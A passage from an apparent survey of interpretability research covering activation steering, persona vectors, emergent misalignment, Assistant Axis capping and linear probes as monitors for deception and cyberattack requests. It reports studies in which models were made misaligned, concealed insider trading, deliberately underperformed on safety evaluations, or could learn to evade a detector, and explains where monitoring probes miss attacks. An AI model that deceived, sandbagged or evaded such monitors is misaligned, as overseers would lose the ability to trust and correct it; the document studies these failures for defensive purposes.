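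Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Koepke and colleagues in which overlap collapsed on larger collections of images. Ten neighbours are 1% of a thousand images but 0.001% of a million, so overlap in the larger collection requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the overlap stays nearly stable.

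*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate the pattern of relations from the distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds global agreement in spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. They point out that every such tree must link each input to its nearest neighbour, and that about 88% of the links the models shared were of this kind, so the apparently global measure was mostly repeating a local one.

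How similar two models appear depends on the metric, the layers, the number of inputs and the correction for chance. The safest finding is their agreement on which inputs are neighbours. It supports the hope that a theory developed for one network will apply to others, but it is too weak to guarantee that a direction found in one model will have a counterpart in another. These scores are useful only for diagnosis, because a developer who learns that two models have an overlap of 0.4 cannot adjust that overlap to change behaviour in a known way.

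### A chip that people already understand

It is hard to know whether a summary has missed how a network works, because nobody has the full answer to compare it with. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers designed and understand exactly. The study simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

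First they removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because each transistor does a small piece of general work, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need at a crucial moment. A researcher who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the chip has transistors for *Donkey Kong*. The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although their function was unrelated to brightness.

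Aggregate measures also failed to show how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in each region of the chip, as neuroscientists do with electrodes, and found rhythms and power-law patterns like those in brain recordings. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few main patterns and recovered some real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip. These regularities were real, but a researcher who had only them would have had no reason to suspect how much they left out.

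A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network because its designers arranged the transistors to carry out exact logical steps, whereas training spreads a network's work over many units and often duplicates parts of it. Networks may therefore be easier to summarise. The experiment is strong evidence against inferring a mechanism from a pattern in the averages, but weaker evidence about any particular measure of a network.

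The same chip also has a target for which an average is nearly sufficient. The power it uses in switching is roughly

P = aCV²f,

where a is the average fraction of the circuit that switches at each tick of the clock, C is its electrical capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. An engineer who halves the clock speed halves this power, and can predict the saving without knowing which game the chip is running.

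## Whether steering along directions gives reliable control

Steering easily passes the first test of usable control because it has a simple setting to change. To make a language model more honest, for example, someone adds an honesty direction to its activations and adjusts the strength, α. It is harder to predict the effect, to measure the side effects, and to get results that hold on new cases. An engineer who halves a chip's clock speed, by comparison, knows in advance how much switching power this will save. Steering must also be compared with two ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour, which are writing an instruction in the prompt and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples).

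### Steering compared with a written instruction

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods in *AxBench*, using two small open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a published list of sparse autoencoder features. Most methods learned each concept from up to 144 example texts, half of which contained it. They then tested whether each method could make the model include the concept in its replies to ordinary instructions.

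Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three marks,

3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

or zero if any mark is zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, so a method gains nothing by filling a reply with bridges and ignoring the question. For the steering methods, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and calculated the score on the other half.

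| Method | What people change | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction that a language model wrote for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A small trained adjustment to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A small set of additional trained weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | One direction, from subtracting averages | 0.239 |
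| Sparse autoencoder | The direction of one feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | The direction that best separates the examples | 0.098 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least three-quarters of the replies steered with a difference of means scored zero on at least one of the three marks. By the same reasoning, between 45% and 89% of prompted replies scored above zero on all three. A version of Zou and colleagues' method averaged 0.127, though it paired examples at random instead of pairing each honest text with a matching dishonest one.

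The gap between prompting and difference-of-means steering was also wider on the larger model. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, while difference-of-means steering scored 0.24 on both. The same difference-of-means directions were among the best at detecting concepts in text, so finding a direction that detects a concept is evidently not enough to make the model express it well.

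The test favours prompting in some ways. It is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge, and no user in this comparison tried to counteract the prompt. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their list leans towards individual words and misses more abstract concepts. The results are strong evidence against using a simple direction where a sentence in the prompt would work, but weaker evidence about traits that a prompt cannot reliably maintain.

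### Later scores on the same benchmark

Later researchers improved several of these scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes the poor result for sparse autoencoders partly to the choice of features. A feature that is active on text about bridges does not necessarily make the model write about bridges. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the score on Gemma-2-9B. Sparse autoencoders then scored highest among the activation-based methods at one of the two layers and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at the other.

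In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got sparse autoencoders close to the LoRA score by using labelled examples to select and name the features. This removes some of the method's appeal, because a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find concepts that nobody specified in advance.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that training a steering direction can work against the model's own tendencies. For example, a model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question. The paper's method trains on pairs of steered and ordinary replies, with the steering strength chosen at random. Adding the direction should make the steered reply more likely, and applying it negatively should remove the concept.

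One method has since outscored prompting, at one layer of each Gemma model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to reproduce the changes in activations that a written instruction would cause. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. In separate tests of following instructions, combining steering with prompting was more accurate than prompting alone, though some models became less coherent.

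Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, while Wu and colleagues had reported about 0.64. It also reports 0.867 for a lighter method called a shift adapter, but shows that a higher score can hide a decline on another measure. Raising the shift adapter's training rate tenfold increased its score from 0.851 to 0.867 but reduced the overlap between its replies and the reference answers from 0.090 to 0.064.

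The 2025 ranking is therefore out of date for the best of the trained methods. It still holds for the plain difference of means, because none of these improvements came from subtracting two averages and adding the result.

### Persona vectors

A direction can be useful even when it is a poor substitute for a prompt. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated process generates replies that show the trait and replies that do not, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first.

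People can use the vector to track or suppress the trait, as with any other direction. Developers can also measure training texts along the vector before training a model on them. If a model's own replies average 0.2 along the sycophancy direction and the replies in a new dataset average 1.5, training on that dataset will probably make the model more sycophantic.

Developers can also add the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. If the vector already produces the sycophancy found in the training texts, gradient descent changes the weights less to produce it.

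### Persona features in misaligned models

Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers tested related uses of directions on models with this problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with 6,000 wrong answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

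The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations from before and after fine-tuning, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

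The feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers also mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, while the model still scored zero on their ordinary 44-question test of misalignment. Misalignment didn't appear on that test until 25% of the answers were incorrect for health advice and 75% for code.

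Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering the misaligned models with individual features lowered their rates of misalignment almost to what they were originally.

In this case, fine-tuning is a strong alternative to steering for repairing the model. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model further on secure code, and after 35 steps only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the figure to 0.5%. Fine-tuning also doesn't require subtracting a direction every time the model runs.

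The early warning is the more distinctive result, because the feature revealed a change that the behavioural test had missed. Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, could detect it easily, and were comparing a model before and after a brief period of training. Finding an unknown fault after months of training would be much harder.

Even a well-chosen feature covers only part of a trait that people describe with one word. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase them. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature might therefore leave the model giving wrong answers.

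### Limits on the Assistant Axis

Adding a fixed vector changes every reply, including those that were already fine. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) proposed intervening only when an activation leaves its usual range. Their direction corresponds to the helpful character that chat models play by default. They instructed three open models to play 275 other roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the default character minus the average over the roles that the model played fully.

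In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end when users asked for help with coding or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Distance from the Assistant end in one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers in the next. The axis measures distance from the default character rather than harm. The "angel" and "demon" characters lie about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers.

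The method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for how far an activation h extends along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 3. If an activation has a component of 4 along the axis, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the component is only 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the component to 3. The correction is never larger than needed to reach τ, whereas steering at a fixed strength can overshoot. Lu and colleagues set τ to the 25th percentile of the values in their sample of 912,000 replies. They applied the cap in eight neighbouring layers of Qwen3-32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B.

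Capping the models reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts in which a user tries to get harmful help by assigning the model a character. Four tests of ability, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, showed no overall loss, and some scores rose slightly.

This is the best evidence that limiting a direction can make a model safer with only minor side effects, because the researchers measured the benefit and the side effects together. But a large reduction can still leave many failures. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Cutting an 80% rate by 60% would leave 32%, while the same harmful questions succeeded less than 5% of the time without an assigned character.

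The researchers also chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the 60% figure probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They checked the chosen settings on separate conversations, including one with a simulated user in emotional distress, but these were case studies rather than a large new sample.

The cap does less well on the fourth test of usable control when the language changes. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B and compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97. The Spanish axis had a similarity of 0.91 to the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.38, so moving an activation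 by 1 along the English axis moves it by only 0.38 along the Swahili one. Axes for languages with less text on the web tended to differ more from the English one.

The English threshold does not transfer to other languages either. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary replies already fell below it, so the cap would alter the model's default behaviour. Yoo and colleagues measured the activations but did not test how a cap would change the replies. When they steered towards the Assistant instead, the rate of harmful help across nine languages fell from 51% to 23%. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength. The English direction is therefore useful in other languages, but each language would need its own threshold.

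Prompting, like a cap, can counter drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their assistant character, although Lu and colleagues' models had stayed steady in shorter coding conversations. A single reminder in the prompt largely restored the character. Adding a reminder requires no access to activations, but a user who wants the model to drift can argue against it.

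### Inputs on which steering fails or reverses

An average improvement, like average loss, can hide failures. If steering raises a score by 2 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the average score still rises by 1.1.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that the success of steering depends mostly on the behaviour people are trying to change rather than on the model. For some behaviours, irrelevant biases in the examples accounted for much of the effect. Many directions still worked well after reasonable changes to the prompt, but several stopped working.

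Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts for collecting the examples would make steering more reliable. All seven types of prompt they tried had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely from input to input and was often the opposite of what was intended. The seven types often produced directions that pointed different ways, yet no type clearly worked best, so a developer can't fix an unreliable behaviour simply by rewording the examples.

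Other interventions have a similar record. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers to favour factual answers. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, extract a task from worked examples and insert it into the activations for a new question. The original studies had used only a handful of models. On the wider set, many models did not improve and some got worse. None of the three methods is the plain difference of means, so the study is less informative about persona directions than about the risk of claiming that a method works after trying it on a few models.

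*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest set of steered replies, 1.4 million, generated with three small models, 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A reply counted as successful if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept, and the study left out cases where the unsteered model had already done both. Success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. These figures understate what a careful user could achieve, because they average over all steering strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong. But even the best single strength had a low success rate when used for every concept and prompt.

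### Strength and side effects

As Fan and colleagues increased the steering strength, the model left out the concept less often but gave incoherent replies more often, so the success rate rose and then fell. The best strength varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase took the model straight from leaving out the concept to writing nonsense.

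Steering strengths also aren't comparable across methods. On two of the models, directions from a linear probe needed about 20 times the strength of difference-of-means directions to have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues likewise found that replies followed the instruction less well as the strength rose, with every steering method they used. A developer who copies a strength from another experiment has little reason to expect the same result.

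Unintended changes in behaviour are harder to check for than loss of fluency. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on many others. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Many of these were probably modest, because the typical significant effect was about twice the smallest the experiment could detect.

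Many of the side effects lay along a single axis from elaborate to terse, so steering towards one behaviour also made the model explain more and take more initiative, or do less of both. This makes the side effects partly predictable, but it could also bias results scored by a language model. If steering towards honesty also makes replies longer, and the scorer rates longer replies more highly, some of the apparent gain in honesty will come from length.

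### Predicting success from geometry

Before generating thousands of test replies, a developer can get a clue about whether a direction will work by checking how well the examples behind it agree. Suppose two pairs of texts give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The direction is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but the similarity falls to 0.32. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the direction alone, even though it describes neither example well in the second case.

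In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that greater agreement between the activation differences for individual inputs predicted more reliable steering. Disagreement can also explain why steering sometimes has the opposite effect. If the difference is +3 for two inputs and −1 for a third along the same line, the average is about +1.7, and adding it pushes the third input the wrong way.

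Another clue is how cleanly the direction separates the two groups of examples. Braun measures this with a discriminability index, d′. We first place each activation a on a scale where the average example without the behaviour is at −1 and the average example with it is at +1:

κ = 2(a − μ)·v/|v|²,

where μ is the midpoint between the averages and v is the direction. In the earlier honesty example, v was (2, 0, −1) and the activation (1, 1, 1) scored 1 against a midpoint of 1.5, which puts it at 2 × (1 − 1.5)/5 = −0.2 on this scale.

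The index then divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

d′ = 2/√(½(variance of one group + variance of the other)).

Suppose both groups are bell-shaped. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. In Braun's experiments, behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

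Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours, such as sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with eight or nine billion parameters. The usual search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour. Calculating d′ takes almost no extra computation, because it uses the same activations as the direction. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and typically achieved 97% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions, and between 90% and 100% on free-text replies, depending on how they calculated the direction.

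Steering can have little effect even at the best layer. On questions about preferring immediate rewards, steering raised the share of intended answers in Gemma-2-9B from 24% to 98%. On sycophancy questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, steering at the best layer raised that share only from 86% to 88%, and steering at the layers with the highest d′ lowered it to 82%. With 50 test questions, the changes in Llama amount to one or two answers.

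Researchers have also looked for properties of the model itself that predict how well steering will work. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes work by Billa, who found that layers more sensitive to small disturbances steered less well, with a correlation of −0.71 across 26 layers in five model families. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that how easily a sparse autoencoder feature steers is correlated with how close its direction is to those of other features. These correlations were at most about 0.4 in size, so closeness accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how easily features steer.

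These measures predict how well steering along a direction works on average, but they are much worse at predicting whether it will work on a single reply. Hundia and colleagues tried to predict individual successes from each activation's position along the direction. This worked on multiple-choice questions when d′ was high, but gave inconsistent results across behaviours and models in free text.

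Fan and colleagues had more success by waiting until the model had begun to write. Their program compares the steered activations for the first few tokens with what they would have been without steering, and predicts whether the full reply will be too weak, successful or incoherent. Its average score was about 0.80 out of 1 for concepts it had trained on and 0.72 for new ones. A developer could use such a program to abandon a bad reply early or to find a suitable steering strength with little computation, but it can't predict how a new prompt will turn out before the model starts writing.

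### Why some directions work better than others

Steering seems to work best when the model already has a single representation of the property, as it does for persona directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona directions before anyone had trained a misaligned model, and checked their effects against random directions. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the Assistant Axis had meaning in models never trained as assistants, where steering along it made the models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

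Surface features of text are harder to steer than personas, topics and overall style. Using a difference of means, Fan and colleagues succeeded 9–12% of the time on concepts such as capital letters and emojis, compared with 20–27% on the broader concepts. A person would find capital letters easier to define, so how simple a behaviour sounds is a poor guide to how easily it can be steered. Braun's explanation is that a single direction is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along a line. Both d′ and the agreement between examples can be used to check for this.

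The reliability of steering also depends on the kind of output. On a multiple-choice question, the direction has to influence only one token, and the experimenters know where that token is. In a long reply, steering acts on every token, and each altered word becomes part of the input for the next. A direction that works on multiple-choice tests is therefore worth trying in free text, but those tests are weak evidence that it will be reliable there.

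For safety, the most useful directions so far have been those that do something a written instruction does not do well. The toxic persona feature revealed a change that 44 test questions had missed, and the cap on the Assistant Axis worked when users tried to change the model's character through their prompts. Both still depend on measurements of a particular model in particular conditions. A developer can use geometry to discard unpromising directions and layers, but has to test the rest on the languages, conversation lengths and kinds of request the model will be used for. Those tests need to measure the average effect and count the replies that get worse.

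## Whether probes hold up on new and rare cases

Probing a network is easier than steering it, because a probe reads the activations without changing them and so can't make a reply incoherent. Directions that steer badly are often good at detecting the same concept. A company can therefore use a probe to block or double-check a request when the activations look dangerous. People choose the score at which this happens. To choose well, they have to know how often the probe will miss a dangerous request or flag a harmless one, including on kinds of input they have not tried.

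### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe is a single artificial neuron whose inputs are the activations of a larger network. To train one, researchers collect texts, label each one as having the property or not, run the network on them and record the activations x at one layer. The probe calculates

p = σ(w·x + b),

where σ is the sigmoid curve and p is the probability that the text has the property. Gradient descent adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is −log p when the property is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. The larger network's weights do not change. With w = (2, 0, −1) and b = −1.5, an activation of (1, 1, 1) gives −0.5 before the sigmoid and a probability of 0.38 after it. A text has many tokens, and the simplest probe averages its scores over all of them.

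Researchers first used probes to find out what information a layer contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which tried to recover facts such as sentence length from activations. A probe used to detect harmful requests needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

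Many papers report the AUC (also written AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Two probes with the same AUC can differ greatly in how well they work as alarms. Suppose one probe ranks 95% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the remaining 5% below every harmless one. Its AUC is 0.95, and it can catch 95% of harmful requests with no false alarms. A second probe that ranks 5% of harmless requests above every harmful one, and the rest below every harmful one, also has an AUC of 0.95, but it can't catch any harmful requests without flagging 5% of all harmless requests.

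Real monitors show a similar gap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents. One that combined activations with the agent's visible behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it was supposed to catch. On a separate set of unfamiliar requests, adding activations raised the share caught from 62% to 71%. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) used probes to detect mistakes in the commands that language models send to other software. Catching 90% of the mistakes meant also flagging about 34% of the correct commands from models with 70 billion parameters, and 50–60% from models with about 8 billion.

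### One harmful request in 10,000

False alarms matter most when the event is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The probe raises about 101 false alarms for each true one. It still helps, because it narrows a million requests to about 10,000, and a flagged request is roughly 100 times more likely to be harmful than an average one. But a company that blocked every flagged request would refuse thousands of harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

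Language models used as detectors have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well they find false references in academic papers. If 2% of references were false, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flagged would actually be real.

Showing that false alarms are rare enough also takes a lot of data. If a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, a researcher can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. The labels have to be very accurate too. If only 100 requests in a million are harmful, and labellers wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, they will mislabel about 1,000 harmless requests.

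### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. One was a plain linear probe, and the others used sparse autoencoder features, which researchers hope correspond to separate concepts. In theory, a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental cues in the training data.

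The test was made difficult by adding jailbreaks to harmful requests and wrapping alarming text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar test set contained requests from other collections, jailbreaks the probes had not been trained on, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature were much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features had enough to fit the familiar data, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

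Smith and colleagues also trained plain probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes performed worse than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The information that the autoencoder lost therefore mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups detected question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could have used this cue to score almost perfectly on held-out examples from the same collection without detecting any harmful intent. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the autoencoders contributed to the plain probe's score even though the probe outperformed them.

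Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. Adding sparse autoencoders as an option alongside five ordinary methods changed the choice on 14 datasets and slightly lowered the average test AUC. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage when there were few examples, one class was rare, some labels were wrong or the type of text changed.

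One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The label "mentions of living rooms" could seem right to someone who had seen only English text, but the feature would not reliably detect those mentions in French.

These experiments are less informative about very rare events. The least common class in the study made up 5% of the examples, which is 500 times the rate of an event that occurs once in 10,000 examples.

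Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such comparisons are not a fair test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even with a perfect list of a model's concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might not work better on new data. He also said that a linear probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody uses its direction to understand anything. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so failing where a plain probe succeeds still counts against the autoencoders. Both points can be right, because a plain probe can be better at detecting harmful intent without explaining how the model works.

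Goodfire, a commercial developer of interpretability tools, argues that earlier tests may have undervalued autoencoders because they mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This criticism is only partly fair, since both 2025 comparisons included test data that deliberately differed from the training data, and Kantamneni and colleagues also corrupted the labels.

But plain probes don't always do well on new data either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model could answer a question, then tested them on four other datasets. Plain probes beat autoencoder features on data like the training data, but the performance of both varied widely on the other datasets.

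### Probes for deception

A developer who wants to detect deception can't easily collect honest and deceptive examples, because the text doesn't show the model's intention. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this problem. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the method gives the model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to act as an honest person and one to act as a deceptive person, and trains the probe to tell which instruction the model received. The method withholds the last five tokens of the statement from the probe, so the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

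The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation, even though it was trained only on simple facts. But it also gave high deception scores to some honest replies, and Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. The probes may partly detect the difference between stating facts and writing imaginatively.

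Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. They also wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and trained a probe with each. Here are some of the AUC scores:

| Test | Original instructions | Best instructions for this test |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model has to lie convincingly | 0.984 | 0.985 |
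| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average over all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUC of 0.374 means the probe usually gave the honest reply a higher deception score than the lie. The right-hand column is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best instructions after seeing the results. When they used a small validation set to choose one probe for every test, the average was 0.721.

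Probes trained on examples from each test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. The activations therefore separate honest from deceptive replies, though these probes may have used cues specific to each dataset. It is harder to get a probe trained on one kind of lie to detect another. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for only about 3%.

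Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. The advice is sensible for known threats, but developers cannot follow it for kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

Training probes on more varied data sometimes helps them handle new cases. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training but reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles after training on varied ones. But a new style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier detection methods that often failed to generalize from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. It also cites evidence that probes can confuse lying with negation, because false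 sentences ("The sky is green") and negated ones ("The sky is not blue") activate similar neurons.

Training a model further can also break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which four models were trained with automatically checked rewards unrelated to the probe. On subjects outside that training, the deception probe's average AUC fell to 0.376. The paper's own experiments suggest that the information a probe looks for can remain in the model even when the probe fails. Truth probes trained only on cooperative contexts scored near zero on some deceptive ones, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on a mixture of contexts scored 1.000. Training a model against a detector is riskier, because the model can learn to avoid the detector instead of the behaviour.

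### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the underlying experiments, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

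The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Monitoring every request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor.

The table compares a plain linear probe, the improved probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction to look for attacks:

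| | Plain probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
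| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The plain probe fails on long requests because it averages over tokens. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens that score 8 each, and every other token scores −1. In a request of 100 tokens, the average is 3.5, well above zero. In a request of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.9995, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

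The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. The attack then scores 8 no matter how much text surrounds it. But a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless passage with a high score. If each harmless passage had a one in ten million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a request with 900,000 of them would trigger a false alarm about 9% of the time. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long requests.

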